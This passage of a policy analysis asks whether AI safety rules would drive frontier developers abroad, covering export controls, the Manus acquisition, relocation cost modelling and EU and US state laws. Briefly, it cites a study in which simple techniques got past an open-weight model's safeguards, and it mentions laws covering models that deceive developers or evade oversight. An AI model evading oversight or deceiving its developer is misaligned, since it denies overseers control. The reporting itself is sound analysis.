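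Commerce could argue that access to a model is different because it lets a rival distil the model. Rozenshtein still thinks it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access because the law hadn't traditionally covered it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later, probably before a court could rule.

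This doubt matters less for relocation, because the letter covered more than use over the internet. It also required a licence for "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, and Rozenshtein considers the weights the part of a model that export law fits best. For 18 days, Anthropic would have needed a licence to move the weights of its two newest models to Vienna. The government needed no new statute or court order to impose this requirement, and Anthropic complied within hours even though it thought the decision was wrong.

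Moving a copy abroad beforehand might not have helped much, because the licence requirement also covered "reexport", meaning sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another.

The order is still weak evidence about whether Washington could stop a whole company from leaving. It covered two models, and Anthropic, which wasn't trying to leave, remained free to lease property abroad, hire there, or register a new parent company in another country. It is also unclear whether the government could have controlled a model that Anthropic had trained in Europe. Officials would have had to argue that their rules applied because the model relied on American chips or know-how, and the June letter didn't test that argument. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that when Commerce lifted the order, it told Anthropic that exporting either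 model no longer required a licence.

The order may even have made leaving more attractive. A control on weights shuts foreign researchers out of their own laboratory's work, and Rozenshtein warns that in the long run this would make it very difficult for American developers to hire them. A company that expected more such orders would have a reason to train its next model abroad.

### Austria's invitation

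The shutdown alarmed European governments. The European Union relies on foreign suppliers for about 70 per cent of its cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). While the models were still unavailable to most users, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission suggesting that the EU look into hosting Anthropic. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that Pröll offered the company "legal certainty, market access, capital" and compatible values.

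Pröll did not say whether this meant a subsidiary, a European stake in the company or something else, and admitted that people would doubt it could work. The Commission had not publicly replied by 29 June, and the American government lifted its order the next day.

A subsidiary in Vienna would not have kept Fable running in June. Anthropic had the weights in the United States, and American law barred it from sending them to the subsidiary without a licence. Austria's offer would have helped only if Anthropic had already trained the model in Europe, which would have required large enough data centres there. The Commission had proposed on 3 June to triple the EU's data centre capacity, but this would take five to seven years, and the Commission had not settled how to pay for it.

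Pröll was offering a government that would be less likely to switch off a product overnight. Austria wasn't competing by offering laxer rules, since European AI rules are stricter than America's. If American developers do leave one day, unpredictable treatment at home may explain it better than any safety rule.

### How China reached a company that had already left

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as researching a subject or building a website. The agent ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so Butterfly Effect was not a frontier developer. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in April. That summer the company moved its headquarters and part of its technical team to Singapore and dismissed most of its remaining staff in China.

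Manus didn't move to escape AI safety rules. American developers did not offer their models in China, and the US government was restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. From Singapore, Manus could more easily raise American money, use American models and sell to customers around the world.

At the end of December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus had been in Singapore for about half a year, and its owners may have thought that China no longer had authority over the company. In January China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. On 27 April China's state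 planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law.

Beijing made no public attempt to stop the developer when it moved its headquarters and part of its team in 2025. The government stepped in only when an American company was about to own the developer. Undoing a sale after four months is also harder than blocking it at the start, because Meta's engineers will remember what they learned about the product even if Meta gives back the shares.

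Beijing did show that leaving doesn't necessarily end a government's power over a company. Xiao and Ji were Chinese citizens, and they were in China when the authorities wanted them there. An American president would find this hard to copy, at least under IEEPA, which exempts travel. But Washington can put pressure on a company abroad through dollar payments and chip supplies, which Beijing mostly can't do. Chinese founders thinking of following Manus to Singapore will now have to consider leaving earlier, or not going back for meetings.

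### Who has these powers, and what else they could do with them

Export controls and emergency powers belong to the national government. California can't require a licence to take chips to Nevada. The American constitution protects people's freedom to move between states and limits states' power to obstruct interstate trade. A state can bargain when a company needs its approval, as California did over OpenAI's restructuring, but such occasions are rare.

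California also couldn't count on the federal government for help. Federal export law doesn't apply to a move from San Francisco to Austin, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI. Woodruff's argument therefore supports a federal safety rule much more strongly than a Californian one.

Smaller countries are somewhere in between. Britain can block the sale of an AI company or its technology on national security grounds, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could probably prevent a foreign buyer from acquiring a British laboratory and moving it abroad, but if the staff resigned and started again in the haven, Britain couldn't cut them off from chips and banks worldwide.

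Small companies can leave before any government thinks of stopping them, as Manus did. Researchers can also resign and start a company outside the United States, as Mistral's founders did. Neither kind of company has a million chips to seize or a famous model to put under licence. To become a frontier developer, however, either would need chips in quantities that Washington can restrict.

A government that can stop a developer from leaving can also use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Amazon's researchers did find a flaw, and the government lifted the controls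 after Anthropic dealt with it, so the order may not have been a punishment. But the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had no good way to tell.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers can no longer regard such requests as voluntary. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model to favour a rival, or give political allies early access before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

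A company that can't leave has less protection against that kind of treatment, because the government no longer has to worry about losing it. The usual substitute is legal limits on what the government can do. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any order to restrict a model and Congress to be able to override it. In Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*, Phillips-Robins, a co-author of the Carnegie paper on data centres, says export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that an administration that fears dangerous models should ask Congress for a law about them.

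## How costly would a safety rule have to be before development shifted abroad?

A government rarely needs to stop a developer from leaving if leaving costs more than obeying the rule. Publishing safety procedures and reporting incidents costs a frontier developer too little to justify moving abroad. A ban on training better models could cost it far more than a move. The cost of requiring approval before release falls in between, and whether it exceeds the cost of moving depends on how the government writes the rule.

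### When does moving pay?

Moving abroad pays if

share of burden escaped × (cost of compliance + cost of delay) > cost of moving + lost sales + (chance of being blocked × loss if blocked)

with every amount covering the same period, which is five years in the examples below.

The cost of compliance is what the developer spends on staff, tests, audits and paperwork beyond what it would have spent anyway. The cost of delay is the profit the developer loses by training or releasing models later, or not at all. The share of these costs that the developer escapes by moving abroad is close to zero if the rule applies wherever the model is sold. Even for a rule on training, the share is below 100 per cent, because the developer has to obey the rule while it builds a site abroad.

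The cost of moving includes only what the move adds. If Larkfield needs a new data centre in either place, only the difference in price counts. The cost of transferring staff and the research progress lost in the disruption also count. Lost sales are sales to customers who leave because of the move, such as government agencies. The last term covers the risk that the government blocks the move and the company is worse off for having tried.

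Since lobbying is often cheaper still, the inequality shows when moving becomes attractive, not when it will happen.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of what existing laws cost are few and rough. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $500 an hour, a rate for outside lawyers, the highest first-year estimate would cost $1.4 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1.4 million every 11 minutes.

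Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to make it look cheap. The estimate covers an earlier version of the bill that required outside audits. Legislators dropped that requirement before the governor signed the bill, as CSIS notes. The estimate leaves out the fees that New York charges developers to fund the office enforcing the law. The final text is close to California's SB 53, so the estimate is probably a fair guide to that law too.

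Rinehart's earlier study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, looked at a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for developers of advanced models. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Business groups called this estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year.

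The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07 per cent of the €2 billion needed to build it. That would pay for five extra staff for about five months, an outside evaluation and documentation. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and it assumed that developers already did much of the safety work. The EU's final code of practice gives no figure, stating only that assessing and reducing the largest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports. Even if the real cost were a hundred times the estimate, it would be well under 1 per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

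Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could add up to 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, and another that it could add up to €400,000 for some types of system. These are consistent with the low figures, because €400,000 is 17 per cent of the cost of a €2.4 million system but only 0.02 per cent of the cost of a €2 billion one. Even Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece against state AI laws, accepts that these laws are "a manageable cost of doing business" for the largest companies.

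Breaking the rules can cost far more than following them. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI*. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, that is about $2 billion.

Developers' own proposals also suggest that the existing duties are light. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if it found those laws a serious burden, though a federal law might also spare it stricter state laws later.

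### Three rules and their price

Suppose Larkfield's revenue stays at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $68 billion a year, for five years. Larkfield has committed in advance to pay for most of its compute, so losing a sale barely reduces its costs. For simplicity, the example treats all lost revenue as lost profit. Real developers, including Anthropic, make such commitments.

The other numbers are mostly assumptions.

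- **Cost of moving:** $10 billion. A gigawatt site costs about $35 billion, and building it in the haven adds 10 per cent, or $3.5 billion. Moving 1,500 people costs $1 million each, and the disruption to research costs $5 billion.
- **Lost sales:** $4 billion. The site takes two years to build, and Larkfield then loses 2 per cent of its revenue for three years.
- **Risk of being blocked:** $8.5 billion. The government has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the move, which would cost Larkfield a quarter's revenue.

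Moving therefore costs $22.5 billion, or about 7 per cent of five years' revenue. A leading developer could afford that. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

| Rule | Burden over five years | Share escaped | Burden escaped | Cost of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and report | $25 million | 60% | $15 million | $22.5 billion | Stay |
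| Three-month approval before release | $34 billion | 60% | $20.4 billion | $22.5 billion | Stay, narrowly |
| Cap on training | $102 billion | 80% | $81.6 billion | $22.5 billion | Move |

For publishing and reporting rules, the table assumes a compliance cost of $5 million a year, well above the estimates for real laws. Moving would still cost 1,500 times what it saved, so no plausible change in the price of data centres or staff would make it cheaper than complying.

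Larkfield might move if the rule bound only companies incorporated in the country, because it could then re-register in the haven for perhaps $10 million in fees and escape the full $25 million at once. Nordea made a similar move when it took its headquarters to Helsinki, though for a much larger saving. But even a 1 per cent chance of losing a quarter's revenue would cost Larkfield $170 million on average, so it would have to be almost certain that the government wouldn't object.

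Suppose a rule requires approval before release, and Larkfield, which releases two major models a year, must wait three months each time. Each wait reduces its revenue during those months by 20 per cent, because some customers choose rivals' newer models. Each wait costs $3.4 billion, so ten waits over five years cost $34 billion. If the rule applies only to models trained in the country, Larkfield could avoid the last six waits by moving.

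This result is easy to reverse. Moving would pay if each wait cost 25 per cent of revenue instead of 20, if the chance of being blocked were 25 per cent instead of 50, or if a slow regulator took six months instead of three. It would also pay if Larkfield already had a large enough site abroad and could escape all ten waits, or if its revenue tripled, since the cost of delay would rise with revenue but the cost of building abroad would not.

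The estimate depends most on whether rivals also have to wait. If every developer selling in Larkfield's markets needs approval, customers have fewer newer models to switch to. If Larkfield's loss were 5 per cent instead of 20, moving would save it only $5.1 billion, even if the move let it escape the rule.

**A cap on a model's capability or training compute** costs Larkfield little at first because its existing model is still among the best, but foreign rivals then overtake it. The table is based on an assumed revenue loss of 10 per cent in the first year, rising by 10 percentage points a year to 50 per cent in the fifth.

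Moving would now save Larkfield more than three times what it would cost. If the risk of being blocked were the only deterrent, the government would have to make Larkfield nearly certain of losing a full year's revenue. Two other changes would keep it at home. If the home market supplied half of Larkfield's sales and was closed to models trained above the cap, moving would cost another $102 billion. If the cap also bound its rivals, Larkfield might lose only a fifth as much revenue by staying, which would reduce the saving from moving to about $16 billion.

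California's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI are milder than a cap on all training, but they might still be expensive. As Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails. Companies tend to describe risks to investors in strong terms, so the claim may be exaggerated. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

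A much less costly rule would drive developers out of a state than out of a country. Suppose a Californian approval rule applied only to developers with staff in the state. Larkfield already trains in Texas, so it would need to move only its people. Moving them would cost $1.5 billion and disruption, say, another $1 billion, so leaving would cost $2.5 billion and save up to $34 billion. The federal government would have no reason to intervene.

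### How close are the rivals?

Whether a safety rule would push development abroad depends on how close foreign rivals are in capability. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a reasonable measure of how close they are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its benchmark score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

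Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, compared with six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. These comparisons also leave out closed developers' unreleased models.

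It's unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of the current lag, 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

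### How much lead would a delay cost?

A duty to publish and report would barely reduce a developer's lead. Staff can do most of the paperwork while the model is training, so the release date need not change.

A three-month approval would delay each release by three months, but the delays would not accumulate from one model to the next. If rivals kept their pace, customers would see the 93-day gap in Raschka's comparison almost disappear. The gap between the developers' laboratories would not change, because Larkfield could keep training while it waited. Rivals would probably slow down a little too, since those that distil Larkfield's models can't start until the models are on sale. Assuming, as a guess, that half of rivals' progress depends on these releases, the gap customers see would narrow by about six weeks instead of three months.

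A cap on training would let rivals catch up in roughly three to ten months, on the measures above, and they could then move ahead. They might find leading harder than following, because they would have no better model to imitate and China has far less compute than the United States. But a cap that lasted for years would give them time to overcome both problems.

Customers could switch quickly. When British capital rules reduced business lending, foreign branches in London replaced about a third of the lost loans. In AI, the best open model costs 60 per cent as much as the leading closed one, according to Mozilla. For some work, a much cheaper model that is a few months older is already the better purchase.

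### What Chinese developers have to do at home

Chinese developers already need a form of approval before release. Measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers political content, but also issues like discrimination and privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

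These rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to restrain research, internal deployment or the release of weights to users abroad. China has also published a safety framework that discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is voluntary.

The Chinese rules don't seem to require much care about dangerous abilities in practice. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result supports the worry that displacement moves activity to less careful developers.

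China requires approval before release, and its developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, which also suggests that such a rule needn't cripple an industry. But they have been following developers elsewhere, and might have been closer to the frontier without the rule.

### Do light rules cost the lead?

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, and cites a study projecting that Colorado's AI law will leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. *The high price of regulating AI*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that constantly changing rules endanger America's large advantage in private investment.

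The Colorado figures are no guide to the cost of frontier safety rules, because they concern a law about discrimination by AI systems that covers many ordinary businesses. The argument that many cheap laws could together become expensive is more serious, but if all fifty states passed separate laws that each cost Larkfield $1.4 million a year, the total would be $70 million, or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The accumulation would matter if the laws contradicted each other, or if each one made it easier to pass a stricter rule such as an approval requirement or a cap. Critics of light rules are often worried about these later rules, and on the numbers above they are right that some of them could lead to the loss of the lead.

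In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that weakening safety rules can't secure a lead because AI capabilities spread too fast. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage of a few months. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

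The first argument is right that rivals match any particular model within months, but by then the leader usually has a better one. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight models are still behind at the end of 2026, more than two years after Llama 3.1. A developer can stay in front for years even though each of its models is ahead only briefly. A short lead is also easier to lose, because a three-month delay matters more to a company three months ahead than to one three years ahead.

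The claim that regulation costs little is true of the publishing duty but not of the training cap. Environmental rules typically make a product somewhat more expensive to produce, whereas a training cap forbids the next version of the product, so research on environmental rules can't show whether a cap would push development abroad.

The two sides also disagree about how much a few months matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to selected partners. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Attackers got one, GLM-5.3, about five months after the announcement.

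The five-month lead helped defenders because Anthropic held the model back instead of rushing to sell it. A three-month wait for approval would have cost the company little, since it wasn't offering the model to the public anyway. A cap that stopped American developers from building Mythos might have been worse for safety, because if Zhipu had still built GLM-5.3, defenders and attackers would have got their first model of this kind on the same day.

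## Can conditions on market access make moving pointless?

Moving abroad to escape a rule is worthwhile only if it frees a developer from most of that rule. A market-access condition removes this advantage because it applies to anyone selling in a jurisdiction, wherever the product was made. A developer that moved abroad but kept selling in Europe would pay for the move and still have to meet the same European rules as before. Car makers have faced such conditions for decades. A Japanese company that builds cars in Thailand must still meet European crash standards to sell them in Europe.

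A condition on market access also limits displacement, as mortgage limits did for banks, because a rival in the haven has to meet it too. But it does little to constrain a developer that doesn't need the market, or a model that nobody sells.

### Whom the laws reach

The EU's rules on general-purpose models come closest to a pure market-access condition. Before selling such a model in the EU, a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative there, so that regulators have someone they can contact and hold to the rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models, and that its rules cover harms the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

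These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine the provider and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine yet, so it's hard to say how far it would go against an unwilling developer.

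California's SB 53 doesn't make coverage depend on sales in the state. *California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A court would still want some connection between the company and the state, but selling there would probably be enough. A developer could therefore move everything to a jurisdiction with looser rules and remain covered because of its Californian customers.

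New York's law asks instead whether each model has a tie to the state. Illinois copied California's definition of a developer.

| Law | Whom it reaches | Position in December 2026 | A model Larkfield uses only inside the company, in the haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market | In force, with enforcement since August | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | In force | Covered on paper |
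| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models with a tie to the state | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not covered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | Safety framework and audits start in 2028 | Covered on paper, with an outside audit |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes this fast. Conditions this light are easy to defend, and no large developer would give up a market to avoid them. It is less clear whether conditions on market access would also work for stricter rules.

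### When strict rules spread

A market-access condition is more powerful when companies follow it everywhere, which is known as a California or Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford set out five conditions for this. The market must be large, the regulator capable and the public willing to accept strict rules. The regulated product or activity must be unable to move out of the regulator's reach, and it must not be worthwhile to make separate versions for separate markets. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied all five conditions to AI.

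A market's size matters relative to other markets, because a company compares the customers it would lose by leaving with those it would keep. California produces 14.5 per cent of American GDP, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, which makes it about 4 per cent of the world economy. The EU makes up about a sixth of the world economy. Neither has close to a majority of a developer's potential customers. Bradford also points out that market size gives a government power only over things people buy and sell. The EU can write human rights into a trade agreement, but it has had little success changing how governments in North Africa treat people who never enter the European market.

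To enforce conditions on market access, a regulator needs enough skill to evaluate models trained elsewhere. SB 53 gives much of this work to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. They support that approach but conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents.

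Support for strict rules has grown quickly. Josephson spent about an hour in 2022 looking for serious public discussion of regulating models by size and found none. Three years later California had a law that regulated them this way, and by the end of 2026 its politicians were proposing to limit self-improving AI.

The fourth condition depends on what the rule applies to. Josephson thought a rule on models built in California would be easy to evade even for companies that stayed in the state, because Google and Meta already trained their models elsewhere. In 2022, neither company listed a data centre in California. A rule on models entering the Californian market avoids this weakness, because the customers would still be in California if the computers moved to Nevada.

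Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that, for AI, the last condition depends on how early in production a company would have to split its product in two. If the rule affects the training data, Larkfield would have to train two models to sell different versions, so it would probably make one compliant model for everybody. If the rule only requires the chatbot to refuse certain questions, Larkfield can switch the refusals on only for Europeans.

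On this reasoning, only some safety duties are likely to spread beyond the market that imposes them. Better security during training protects the only copy of the model, so people everywhere benefit. A published safety framework also spreads, because anyone can read it. But a wait for approval delays release only in the market that requires it, and safeguards added at the end of development are easy to leave out elsewhere.

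There is little evidence that AI rules have already spread this way. Developers publish safety frameworks that apply worldwide, but it's hard to credit SB 53 for this because, according to the law's own findings, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily before it passed. CSIS likewise finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

Josephson guessed that the chance of a California effect was about 80 per cent for a rule on models trained on Californians' personal data, 20 per cent for a rule triggered by training compute, and 80 per cent for a law like the EU's. The personal-data rule would be hard to escape, because language models learn from so much of the internet that no developer could reliably remove Californians' data, wherever it trained. But Josephson concedes that voters might think using privacy law for safety is a stretch.

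The low figure for compute now looks too pessimistic. It rested partly on a lack of public demand, and that demand has since appeared. Josephson's other reason was that a company could save a copy of a model before its training crossed the threshold and sell that copy in California. SB 53 largely prevents this because it defines which developers are covered rather than which products. Once Larkfield has trained one model above 10^26 operations, it needs a safety framework for all its frontier models, even if Californians can buy only the smaller copy.

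### How much can one market demand?

Suppose Larkfield has moved to the haven and makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU. On revenue of $68 billion a year, giving up those sales would cost it $51 billion over five years, so it would be very unlikely to do so to avoid $25 million in publishing and reporting costs. It wouldn't leave the EU market over a three-month approval either. On the assumptions used earlier, delaying every release worldwide would cost $34 billion, but a European approval delays only European sales, so it would cost 15 per cent of that, or $5.1 billion.

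A cap on training is harder to enforce through market access. If the EU refuses any model trained above the cap, Larkfield can sell Europeans an older model and everybody else a newer one. That would cost it about $15.3 billion, or 15 per cent of the $102 billion it would lose by obeying the cap everywhere. Europe would get worse models, and Larkfield would keep training in the haven.

To change what happens in the haven, the EU would have to ban every product of any company that exceeded the cap anywhere. Larkfield would then lose $102 billion by obeying the cap or $51 billion by leaving Europe, so it would leave.

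A market can impose a worldwide condition only if its share of the developer's sales is larger than the share of revenue that the condition costs. The cap costs Larkfield 30 per cent of its revenue. The EU's share of Larkfield's sales is well below that, though the EU and the United States together would probably exceed it. This comparison may understate Europe's power somewhat, because rivals selling there would face the same choice, and each one that obeyed the cap would make obeying cheaper for Larkfield.

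When a developer keeps a model out of Europe, as several have done for a while, the rule doesn't affect how the developer builds it.

### Models anyone can download

These laws still apply when a developer gives a model away. Putting weights on a public website counts as placing them on the EU market, and the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't extend its open-source exemptions to models that pose systemic risk. SB 53 treats making a model available for copying as deploying it.

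A developer can exclude Europe from its licence, as Meta did for some Llama models. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a European company that builds such a model into a product and sells it becomes responsible for the model. This is a sensible way to protect European customers, but it does nothing about criminals who download the same files and ignore the licence.

Enforcement is the larger problem. If a developer in the haven has no European revenue, offices or bank accounts, the European Commission can fine it but may never collect. European regulators could still stop cloud companies from offering the model, which would matter to businesses that want a reliable service, but they couldn't recall open weights that people had already downloaded. Conditions on market access therefore do little to constrain the open-weight rivals a few months behind the frontier, unless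 those rivals also want to sell a paid service in Europe or America.

### Models that never go on sale

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

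Conditions on market access work through sales, so they are less effective when a developer uses a model only in-house. A developer might keep a model in-house for good safety reasons and still use it to write code, run experiments and train its successor. Unlike a drug company, which needs approval before it earns anything from a new drug, the developer can profit from a model that no regulator has approved.

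The EU Act is unclear about such models. Its preamble says the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could reasonably argue that an internal model which writes most of the code for Larkfield's European chatbot is essential to a service. It would have more trouble arguing this about a model that only does research in the haven, and it might not know the model existed.

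The American laws deal with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

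These duties give the state some information but no power to stop anything. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury. The developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until outsiders get access. The state can recover at most $1 million per violation.

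The Illinois General Assembly goes further by requiring a yearly audit of the whole framework, including the part on internal use, and the auditor can see the versions the public can't. Its law also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An auditor with a right to see records from the haven would be a real improvement over relying on Larkfield's own account. But the audits don't start until 2028, and at OpenAI's and Anthropic's present pace, much internal work will be finished by then.

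New York's law would be the easiest for Larkfield to get around because it applies model by model. Larkfield could sell an older model in Manhattan and keep its best one in the haven.

The obvious fix is to regulate the whole company if it sells any product. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large businesses that develop frontier AI instead of individual models, as governments already do with banks and insurers. Its main reason is that thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date. This approach would also help with relocation, because Larkfield couldn't sell one model in New York and keep regulators away from the others. It would have to give up all its sales there to keep regulators out of its research.

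Conditions on market access cannot directly constrain a developer that sells nothing in any strict jurisdiction. Investors will sometimes pay for research alone: Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. But that is less than a tenth of what a gigawatt data centre costs. A developer with no customers would probably need funding from a very rich government to stay at the frontier, and other countries could do little to influence that government by restricting market access if it wanted the model for its own use.

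American states also face constitutional limits. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that the constitution stops states from imposing too much of the cost of their AI laws on the rest of the country. The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in that conclusion, and the Supreme Court has allowed more than the paper suggests. In 2023 the Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

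A state could cite the pork case to defend conditions on how Larkfield trained the model it sells there. The case offers less support for rules on a model that never enters the state, since California's law didn't govern the pork that the same farmer sold in Ohio. A state would therefore have the most trouble defending in court the company-wide rule that would best close the internal-deployment gap. Under a December 2025 executive order, the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CSIS. Congress or the EU could write the same company-wide rule without this problem.

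### The carbon border charge

The EU already has a rule that covers emissions from foreign factories, which it introduced because it feared relocation. European steel makers have to pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to produce abroad. For years the EU dealt with this by giving exposed industries most of their emission permits free. It is now gradually replacing the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has applied since 1 January 2026 to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

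The importer pays the price of a European permit for each tonne of emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. Suppose permits cost €75 a tonne and making a tonne of Turkish steel caused two tonnes of emissions. When the charge is fully phased in in 2034, the importer would owe €150 per tonne of steel, less whatever the producer paid in Turkey. A German steel maker that moved to Turkey would save no carbon costs on the steel it sent back.

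If a foreign factory doesn't provide verified figures, the importer has to use default values, which include a mark-up. The EU can't force a Turkish steelworks to admit inspectors, but it can make withholding the figures expensive. Similarly, if Larkfield wouldn't show inspectors how it had trained a model in the haven, an AI regulator could presume that it had taken no precautions and treat the model accordingly.

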